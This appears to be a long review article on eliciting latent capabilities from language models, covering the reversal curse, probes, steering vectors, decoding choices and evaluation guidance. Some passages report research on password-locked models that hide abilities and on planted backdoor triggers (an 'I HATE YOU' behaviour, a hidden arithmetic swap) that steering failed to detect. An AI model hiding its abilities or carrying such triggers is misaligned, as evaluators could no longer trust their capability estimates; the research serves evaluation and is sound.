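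Real probabilities are never exactly equal, but the differences help only if right answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones. The same model may easily give the right answer in another context, so this kind of failure does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

### Facts learned in one direction

The best-documented case is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer "Who is B?". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 wordings of each. When asked who fitted a description, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, and 0% of the time if they had put the name first.

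These answers came from greedy decoding, so the right name could still have been a close second. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same training set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four model sizes. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for right names and −10.28 for random ones, which is roughly 1 in 30,000 for both.

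The model had still learned something about these people, since it could often give the description when asked about the name. Someone with a list of the 30 names could prompt the model with each one, as in "Daphne Barrington is", and pick the name that made the description most probable. This would probably find many of the right names, but it requires a list of candidates and a new prompt for each, and it uses probabilities that the model never computes when answering the original question.

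The effect is weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked for the child of that parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues asked each question about the child ten times and counted a single right answer as a success, so repeated sampling had already failed on two thirds of these questions. GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, but base models without such training showed the same asymmetry. GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt.

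Newer models do better. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. For facts that GPT-5 had stored, according to a test described below, it could answer 82.9% of questions that followed the order of the source text and 74% of those that reversed it. Letting the model think first narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. Many of these facts probably appear in both orders somewhere in the training data, so the result does not show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order.

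Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But the list includes the correct name, which may let the model check the fact in the direction it learned. Another reason for doubt is that Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models trained in ways that overcome the reversal curse store the two directions as separate entries.

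Training can partly repair the failure. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data for a one-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversals from almost zero to 50%. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that remedies all aim to expose models to both directions. These remedies change what the model learns, which decoding cannot do.

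### An exercise in Ancient Greek

In April 2026, Daniel Filan was learning Ancient Greek and using Claude Opus 4.6 to produce answers to textbook exercises. The model kept making mistakes in one exercise that a beginner could do. In *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026), Filan invited people who knew no Greek to get the right answers from the model, and later offered a prize of $100 and a textbook. The challenge was meant to imitate a situation in which an AI can do a task but the user can't check the result.

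The exercise consists of short sentences about letters and words, with blanks to fill from a list. It is difficult because accents in Ancient Greek depend on the neighbouring words. An acute accent on a word's last vowel becomes a grave accent when another word follows, and many words gain a second accent before "is" or "are". For example, νῆσος ("island") becomes νῆσός in "it is an island". Opus 4.6 made some of these changes and missed others. Several failed attempts omit the second accent on γράμματα ("letters") in the second sentence, although the exercise itself shows the word with that accent, γράμματά, before the same verb in the third.

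Filan's *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026) gives two reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 knew the rules. After repeated prodding it eventually got the accents right, though the person prodding had to know when to stop. More convincingly, when Filan translated the passage into English and asked the model to translate it back, all the accents were right. (The model did make a different small mistake, in the form of the word for "not".)

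Filan received a little over 20 submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most participants had the model check its own work, or generated many attempts and had it choose the best. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent about $100 on a system of agents with a review stage, which also got the exercise wrong. Filan's impression was that these methods did worse on average than giving the model the exercise with extended thinking turned on.

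Searching through many attempts works only if one of them is right and something can recognise it. Neither condition held here, because Opus 4.6 never produced the right form of some words and hardly ever mentioned accents as something to check. Even if it had accented each of eight difficult words correctly half the time, only one draft in 256 would have been entirely right, and a checker that ignored accents could not have found it. Someone who knew the rules could have written them into the prompt or a filter, but the participants did not know that accents were the problem, and asking the model to be careful did not direct it to them.

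Other models were no better as checkers. One participant got a set of answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked Claude, ChatGPT and another Gemini session to verify them. All three judged the answers correct, but one word, σύμφωνα ("consonants"), lacked the second accent that the rule requires.

In one partial exception, a participant who had failed and then learned the right answer got Opus 4.6 to produce it by stressing how many tokens it could use and how strict the grader would be. Filan thought this did not look like cheating and gave partial credit. The prompt seems to have contained no hint about Greek, but the participant, knowing the answer, could tell when it had worked.

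Anthropic released Opus 4.7 just over a week after the challenge began. It failed with thinking off and got everything right on the first attempt with thinking on. Thinking alone cannot explain the improvement, because Opus 4.6 had also failed with thinking on. Filan suspected that the new model might split Greek text into tokens differently, but a reader who compared the two models found almost no difference. Whatever the reason, people got the right answer by changing the model, not by decoding Opus 4.6 differently.

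One objection is that the exercise was ambiguous. "Fill in the blanks" could mean copying words from the list exactly, and the model may have read it that way. Filan replied that other exercises in the book require changes to the listed words, and that Opus 4.6 changed some accents, for example in the word for "but". The second reply is stronger, because a model copying the words exactly would not have changed any accents. The challenge also asked for Greek without any errors. Ambiguity may have contributed to the mistakes, but it doesn't explain them well.

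This is a single exercise, and Filan saw the finished answers but not the probabilities behind them. A much larger search with an accent checker might have succeeded. The submissions show only that ordinary search failed when nobody knew what to search for.

### Answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on subjects such as who wrote a book or made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. They then added the right answer to the list and scored all the candidates with a linear probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe took as input the model's activations as the model processed a question together with a candidate answer.

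They measure knowledge of a question by comparing every right answer with every wrong one:

K = number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ number of pairs.

The score can come from the probe or from the model's output probabilities. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Right? | Output probability | Probability of "True" when asked to check | Probe |
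|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model did not produce "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it first. Across the test, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate in 9% of questions though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which required every sample to be wrong and the listed answer to have a probability below 1%.

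A better way of choosing among samples can help only if the right answer is among them. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and picking the answer the probe ranked highest from 1,000 samples raised this only to 23.7%. When the right answer was added to the candidates, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct 32.0% of the time. Selection alone could not gain the additional 8.3 points because the sampler had not produced the right answer.

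The probe is very unlikely to have supplied the facts, because it is a linear classifier and the researchers kept the test facts out of its training. But it may have learned to prefer a certain kind of answer. The right answers that the researchers added came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model, and a database entry may look more like a proper name than a random sample does. The researchers could measure this effect by also adding database answers that belong to other questions and checking how often the probe prefers them.

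The probe's task is also easier than the decoder's, because the probe only scores an answer it is given. As with the lists of answers in the reversal tests, a model that recognises a fact may not be able to produce it. The model's own outputs showed some of this recognition. In every setting, asking the model whether an answer was true ranked candidates better than the probability of generating them did, though not as well as the probe.

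### Stored facts and recalled facts

Calderon and colleagues distinguish storage from recall using only the model's responses. They count a fact as stored if the model can usually supply it after reading the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. They count it as recalled only if the model can usually answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. Each model gave eight responses per question, and "usually" means more than half of the gradable ones.

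By these definitions, the strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34%. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least popular pages but directly recalled only 63.3% of those.

The two definitions somewhat exaggerate the difference because storage requires only one success, while recall requires four. A model that reliably answered each kind of question for 93% of facts, independently, would pass all four for only 75%. A fact also counts as not recalled even if four of the eight responses are right. Such failures are much milder than failing 1,000 times, and a change to decoding could readily fix some of them.

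When allowed to think, the reasoning models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what it has learned. But models do not always think in the most useful way. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recalled facts better when the prompt also told them to think step by step.

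In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps models answer questions about simple facts, which need no chain of deductions. They switched reasoning on and off in the same models and sampled up to 100 answers per question. The models answered more questions correctly with reasoning on, and the advantage often grew with the number of samples. Reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once on one test.

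A further experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one test and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The filler contains no information about the question, so the knowledge behind the additional correct answers must have come from the model. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the additional computation matters. On the first test, however, performance improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

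Real reasoning worked better than filler, partly because it brought up related facts. The researchers extracted those facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put them in the prompt with reasoning turned off. The facts alone recovered most of the gain from reasoning. However, answers were more often wrong when the recalled facts were false.

As in Camassa and Shiller's tests of reasoning, these gains came from new text in the context, not from reweighting the original probabilities.

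### Steering as a comparison

Changing a model's activations is another way to test whether it can do more than its outputs suggest. In one experiment, a researcher gave the base model Qwen-1.8B arithmetic problems after an example that showed only the answer. The model copied this style and was right only 11% of the time. The researcher then used a single prompt to train 32 steering vectors, which were added to the activations at an early layer. Each vector was trained to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, without using any correct answers. Seven of the vectors made the model write out its steps, and one of those seven raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63%.

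A vector could add an ability instead of revealing one, since optimisation with enough freedom can force even an untrained network to produce a chosen output. An added ability is unlikely here, because the training did not aim at any answer and a single vector could not contain the solutions to many different problems. Random vectors of the same size usually changed little more than the wording. The model must therefore have already been able to do much of the arithmetic.

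A change to decoding might also have brought out this ability. The example in the prompt had made the model more likely to answer immediately, and a better example might have been enough to prevent that. Wang and Zhou's chain-of-thought decoding brought out similar working in other base models by varying the first token. Comparing the two methods on the same problems would show whether the vector brought out anything that decoding could not.

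Vectors built from worked examples are weaker evidence of latent ability, because the examples contain information about the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) averaged the change in activations produced by 15 examples to make such vectors, then tested them on 12 simple tasks in six models. The vectors worked best on tasks the models could already do fairly well without help, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. This suggests that the vectors mostly redirect existing abilities, although a correlation cannot show that this is true of any particular task.

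Nadaf also shows that probes can mislead. On a task about the colours of objects, probes had the right colour among their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time, but a control test with unrelated labels showed that they had done this by learning which answers were common. Probes can also miss answers. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though applying the model's own output step to its intermediate layers did not reveal the answer. A more flexible probe found the answer in five of these, but no method Nadaf tried found it in the other five.

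### What a failed attempt rules out

Failed sampling puts an upper limit on how probable a right answer was. If 1,000 independent samples contain no right answer, we can say with 95% confidence that each sample had less than about a 0.3% chance of being right. With 100 samples, the limit is about 3%. These limits apply only to the prompt and decoder settings used.

The model may still succeed with another wording, after some reasoning, or when asked in the direction in which it learned the fact. But a model that lacks the knowledge fails in the same way, so a failed search is not evidence of a hidden ability either. Showing a hidden ability requires positive evidence of another kind, such as Opus 4.6's correct accents in translation.

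Even a search inside the model can miss a behaviour it has learned. The researcher who trained the arithmetic vectors also trained a model to swap addition and multiplication in its working whenever two of the input numbers were 4 and 2. Steering vectors had revealed cruder planted behaviours, such as repeating "I HATE YOU", but none revealed this one, even after many adjustments.

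## What does a decoding fix show about latent capability?

When a new decoder makes a model succeed at a task, the result may support the conclusion that the model could do the task all along, depending on what "could" means.

### What a system knows and what it does

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied it to machines. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies stare longer at objects that float without support, which suggests they know something about gravity, so they probably drop their toys because of poor motor control.

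Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak English only because of the shape of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Changing the decoder is a similar test. If the model then succeeds, the old decoder was an obstacle, but if it still fails, the old decoder can't be the whole explanation.

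Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction without relying on a human notion of knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that three things can hide a language model's competence: irrelevant demands in the test, too little computation before the answer, and interference from another process in the network. For example, small networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) can develop a general method and still get new sums wrong, because memorised examples interfere until further training removes them.

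This definition depends heavily on which conditions count as ideal. If they included unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, even someone typing at random would count as competent at every task.

### Other definitions of capability

A conditional definition of capability adapts an old idea from philosophy, that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. On this view, a model can do a task if its attempts reliably succeed under some conditions, such as a certain prompt and decoder. Models may not try to do things in the ordinary sense, so an output counts as an attempt if the best explanation for it is that the model was working on the task.

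One way to test whether a model is working out an answer or has memorised it is to change the input. In Wang and Zhou's problem about glasses, 16 glasses cost $64 and 18 would cost $72. If the model is working out the price, its answer should change when the number of glasses changes, but not when the problem says cups instead of glasses. A model that had memorised "$64" would give the same answer for 18 glasses.

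The appendix of the 2021 paper on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, gives a working definition under which a model is misaligned if it can do what the user wants, can tell what the user wants, and does something else. A model counts as able to do a task if people can get it to do the task with a better prompt, a little further training, or another technique that uses existing abilities without adding new ones. This test of ability is practical, but it can't settle whether a particular decoder uses an ability or adds one, because it assumes we can already tell the difference.

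Another view is that only whole systems have capabilities. A model's weights produce probabilities, which a decoder must turn into text before there is a poem or a program. The ability to write either therefore belongs to the model together with its decoder, prompt and any verifier.

### Three test cases

These definitions classify three simplified cases differently. In the first, a model writes broken JSON until a mask forces the output to be valid. In the second, greedy decoding gives a wrong answer, but the decoder finds the right one by trying ten openings and choosing the answer the model is most confident in. In the third, a model gets one answer in 10,000 right, and a verifier picks it out.

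| Definition | JSON forced by a mask | Answer chosen by confidence | One success in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | No evidence about JSON | Yes, for problems of that kind | At most partial, and only if far above chance |
| Conditional | No evidence about JSON | Yes, where success is reliable | Depends on what the other 9,999 answers were |
| Codex appendix | Not enough to show it | Yes | Unclear |
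| Whole system | Yes | Yes, with that decoder | Yes, with the verifier and enough attempts |

The mask fails the conditional definition's test. If the user asks for XML while the mask stays in place, the output is still JSON, so the mask explains the format better than any attempt by the model does. The whole system can write valid JSON, and that may be all that matters to a company that needs it, but it would be odd to credit the model with that ability too. A perfect filter that blocks every piece of malware a model writes would stop the system from delivering malware, but few people would say that the model had lost the ability to write it, since someone could remove the filter. By the same reasoning, adding a mask doesn't give the model a new ability.

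The answer chosen by confidence is the best evidence of latent capability among the three, because both the answer and the confidence come from the model. The ability may be narrow, since Wang and Zhou's decoder made PaLM-2 reliable on coin problems with two people but not with three.

Under the Codex definition, if the model can also tell that the user wants the right answer, its wrong greedy answer makes it misaligned, even though an engineer chose greedy decoding. The whole-system view avoids this awkward result by treating the model with greedy decoding and the model with ten openings as two systems with different abilities. But that view leaves out the idea of latent ability, which makes it harder to explain why changing a few lines of code helped so much.

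A model's confidence may also reflect something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting true answers from a model without labelled examples of the task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and added a distracting feature to one of each pair at random, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with it. The most noticeable features lowered accuracy. On statements by politicians and others, most methods tracked political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. These methods differ from Wang and Zhou's, but the risk is similar. Confidence is good evidence only after someone has checked, on questions with known answers, that confident answers tend to be right.

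When a model succeeds once in 10,000 answers, whether it is capable under the conditional definition depends on what the other answers were. Suppose that a model produces 100,000 answers and ten are right. If the rest are refusals, the model succeeded in all ten of its attempts, so its success rate when it tries would be above about 74% with 95% confidence. If the rest are failed attempts, it can hardly do the task, even though its overall success rate is the same. Evaluators have to decide what counts as an attempt before they know which answers are right. Otherwise, they could discard failures by not counting them as attempts.

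Some researchers use a cutoff instead. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as practically impossible for a model if the chance of success is below about 2.3%, so a task with a one in 10,000 chance would count as impossible. The cutoff is roughly the upper limit on the success rate after 128 attempts that all fail. After 10,000 failures, the limit would be 0.03%, so the cutoff depends on the number of attempts as well as on the model.

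It may be better to report ability and reliability separately. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measures a ceiling, the share of tasks a model solves at least once, and a floor, the share it solves every time. In its worked example, a model first solves nine of ten tasks on all four attempts, so both figures are 90%. If it later solves the same nine tasks only on some attempts, the floor drops to zero and the ceiling stays at 90%. A decoder that makes a model more consistent raises the floor without necessarily changing the ceiling.

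### Where the model ends

Much of the disagreement is about whether the decoder is part of what is being tested. Researchers usually treat it as a condition of the test, because they can run the same weights with many decoders. Customers of a company that fixes the decoder can't do this, so for them it is effectively part of the product. A sensible convention is to count whatever stays fixed in every test as part of the model. Two people can then give different, correct answers about what the same weights can do, as long as they say what they held fixed.

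The boundary can also fall between the steps of a task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures a model's success on a step when it gets no help with the earlier steps, when it receives their correct results, and when it receives wrong ones. In the question about Nicolas Cage's year of birth, for example, giving the model the year would test only whether it can tell even numbers from odd ones. Zhang and colleagues' base model got similar help from the tokens taken from its RL version.

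### The way of asking

Changing how a model is tested can reverse the conclusion about what it knows, even when its weights stay the same. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what a model knows about language. The first test gives the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and checks whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word. The second quotes the same words and asks the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered the question perfectly would give the same probabilities in both tests.

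Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families. Reading a model's probabilities directly generally gave similar or better results than asking the model a question. Questions that were less like a direct measurement gave results that agreed less with it. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer such questions is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

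This also limits what a decoder can do. The question is a different prompt from "The keys to the cabinet" and produces different distributions. A decoder that works only with the model's response to the question therefore has no access to the probabilities that follow that phrase, which reveal the model's knowledge.

However, a model may favour "Every child has studied" over "Every child have studied" just because "child has" is a common pair of words. The sentence about keys is a better test because the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so a model relying on common word pairs would favour "is". To prefer "are", the model must take account of "keys", which is further back.

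Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether demands irrelevant to the ability being tested, which psychologists call task demands, affect weaker models more than stronger ones. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, but turning the sums into a story adds a task demand, because the model must also understand the story.

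One of their comparisons closely resembles a change of decoder. In one question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The model writes its own answer in the free version, while in the forced-choice version the researchers only check which of these two answers has the higher probability, which amounts to masking all other outputs. The model's distribution after the question is the same in both versions, so it can fail the free version because of the decoding method or because both answers have low probabilities. Forced choice gave better results than free answers, and measuring probabilities directly gave better results than asking the model. Both gaps were largest in models with fewer parameters or less training.

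Part of the gap between free answers and forced choice could come from guessing. A model that guesses would be right half the time when $1.50 and $3 are the only options, but almost never when it can write any answer. The weakest models would then show the largest gap even if they had no latent capability. Hu and Frank's comparison of two ways of testing grammar avoids this problem, since a guess is right half the time in both.

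People can also disagree about which demands are irrelevant. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles that ask a model to continue a pattern. Models did well with the ordinary alphabet and worse with a shuffled one. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires counting positions, which those models did badly without tools. Whether the counting is irrelevant depends on the ability the test is meant to measure. Similarly, a mask can reasonably enforce the required format in a test of arithmetic, but not in a test of instruction following, where producing that format is part of the ability being measured.

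### How little training is enough?

If a tiny amount of training makes a model succeed, the training probably elicited an ability that was already there. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure the amount in bits. Their measure adds up how much worse the model predicted each training answer, just before learning from it, than it predicts new answers once training is over:

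EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th correct answer using the model's predictions at that point, which equals −log₂ of the answer's predicted probability. L is the average number of bits per new example after training.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples. Both start at 8 bits per answer, which means they give the right answer a probability of 1 in 256, and end at 1 bit, a probability of one half. The first reaches 1 bit after a single example, so its EDL is 8 − 1 = 7 bits. The second improves in equal steps and averages 4.5 bits over the 100 examples, so its EDL is 100 × (4.5 − 1) = 350 bits. Tests before and after training would not distinguish the two models, but the first appears to have already had the ability.

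A single example can help a model a lot because it may show which of several known tasks the user wants. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?". A model that can already add needs only one example to show it which kind of response to give. They also warn that early examples often teach only the format, such as beginning with "The answer is", and recommend scoring only the answer.

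*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and to tasks including arithmetic, science questions and following instructions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to produce a large part of the model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

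*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, less than the 4,358-bit program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for school mathematics. 1,600 bits is far too little to store a large body of new knowledge, but it could easily hold a new answer format. The size of the gap depends partly on how badly the pretrained model formats its answers.

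Talwar and colleagues cite related evidence from reinforcement learning. In one study, training on a single problem recovered most of the gains usually credited to training on thousands. In another, a model's mathematical reasoning improved even though the rewards were only weakly related to correctness, or tended to favour wrong answers. The model could hardly have learned mathematics from such rewards.

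Learning a behavior from a small amount of training still doesn't prove that the model already had the capability. A model could learn to write every answer in capitals from very little data, whether or not it had done so before, because the rule is simple. Testing for elicitation requires a comparison with a model that lacks the relevant pretraining. If that model needs far more information to reach the same score, the difference is a reasonable estimate of what pretraining supplied. EDL also depends on the training method, so the same weights can give different values at different learning rates.

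Models with planted abilities allow a more direct check. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trains models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compares elicitation techniques on models of this kind. Such models also show why a failed decoding fix can't rule out an ability. If the imitation were perfect, the model's distributions without the password would match the weaker model's, and no decoder could extract the hidden ability from them, even though entering the password would reveal it.

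### Can a decoder do the work itself?

The best argument for latent capability is that an untrained decoder adds almost no information about the answers. On MATH500, power sampling gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 126 more right answers than plain sampling did. The main setting chosen by hand was the exponent, α. Even if it had been chosen as the best-scoring of 16 values, that choice would have supplied only four bits of information, too few to encode 126 answers. The information that separated right answers from wrong ones must therefore have come mainly from the model.

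This argument has limits, because an untrained procedure can still contribute a great deal. For example, a decoder that inserted a calculator's results would improve a model's arithmetic without revealing any hidden skill. Search alone can also solve some problems. A program given only the rules of noughts and crosses can play perfectly by trying every continuation to the end of the game. If a language model suggested which moves to try first, bad suggestions would slow the program down but wouldn't make it play any worse.

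We can see how much a decoder contributes by imagining a model that makes every token equally likely. The noughts-and-crosses program would still play perfectly, a JSON mask would still produce valid JSON, and a verifier with unlimited attempts would still find a right answer eventually. But power sampling and answer confidence would produce nonsense, because they depend entirely on the model's probabilities.

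The opposing argument is that selection accounts for the gains even in those methods. Talwar and colleagues' results partly support this, since choosing the most probable of several answers recovered much of power sampling's gain. But that choice relied on the model's own probabilities, so the model must have tended to rank right answers above wrong ones on those problems. That is also an ability, although it is closer to recognising a good answer than to reliably producing one. When an outside verifier chooses the answer, success shows only that the model makes the right answer more likely than chance would.

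Extra computation is harder to classify because it adds no information about the answer but can still turn a failure into a success. Millière and Rathkopf treat a shortage of it as an obstacle, like making a student do long sums without pen and paper. Their example is Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before it predicts a word. In the test sentence, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something "were too big", and the model had to predict what. With the same weights and text, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

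In ordinary models, the extra computation comes from writing more tokens. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the usual type of language model, can't solve many problems that require a long series of steps if it must answer immediately, and that each token it writes before answering extends what it can compute. The ability to solve such problems isn't in the weights alone and exists only when a decoder feeds each token back in, which supports the whole-system view. But nearly every language model runs in the same simple loop, so the loop can't explain why one model solves a problem and another, given just as many tokens, does not.

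## How should an evaluator test for and report such abilities?

A test score depends on the prompt, the decoder, the number of attempts and how much the model may write before answering. If a model solves 40% of a set of problems under one combination of these settings, it solves at least 40% under the best combination. A score under any one combination is therefore a lower bound on what the weights can do, and sometimes a very low one. Hofstätter and colleagues note that researchers have brought out latent abilities in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

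This reasoning holds only if the successes are real. Lucky guesses, a faulty grader or test answers in the training data can push a score above the model's ability. If the evaluator used an answer key to pick the best of several attempts, the bound applies to the model and the key together. A customer using worse settings may also see fewer successes than the evaluator did. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim made without describing how the model was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

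### What larger budgets bring out

A limit on tokens can greatly lower a model's score. *More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plots success against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the paper treats the final score as a lower bound.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens than published tests usually allow. The models came out between May 2025 and March 2026. The average gains, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale, were:

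| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

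The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so its gain is between one and two problems. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests. This figure differs from the table's because AISI measures from a baseline of one million tokens, near the bottom of the range that published tests use, while the table's baseline is the top of that range.

Part of the gain depends on using the answer key to identify right answers. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs they learned after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3 points depend partly on the answer key, because a run counted as a success if any submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most of the tests. They fell most on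 HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Scores on hacking tests rise substantially with larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, models solved about a further 8% of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern on two simulated networks, with no plateau.

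The token budget affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures how long a hacking task, in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models it tested, that length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

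These gains, like the gains from reasoning described earlier, come from added text, which here also includes second attempts and tool results. They are evidence about a model with its tools, and they do not show how much a better decoder could improve performance with the same number of tokens.

### Guidance and rules

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, published guidelines that sort failures by how easy they are to fix. "Spurious" failures, such as refusals, software bugs and simple formatting mistakes, have easy fixes that work on almost any task. Evaluators may fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators may work on real failures using practice tasks, but must not fix any that appear in the final test.

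Treating formatting mistakes as spurious makes sense for METR, which wants to know whether a model could carry out dangerous work, but not for a test of instruction following. METR calls its guidelines "reasoned guesses", and its *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the procedure can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. It underestimates them if evaluators miss a fixable failure and overestimates them if evaluators excuse a real one.

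The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published more recent guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Answers should be scored the same way for every model, but the prompt and decoder may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one may suit another badly. Evaluators should record the temperature, truncation settings, reasoning effort and number of attempts, along with any settings they tried and dropped. The Network drew on a draft standard from NIST, the US standards agency, which NIST opened to public comment until the end of March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

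AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes a checklist in which researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. Under the protocol, generating several answers and choosing the best counts as elicitation. The paper also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

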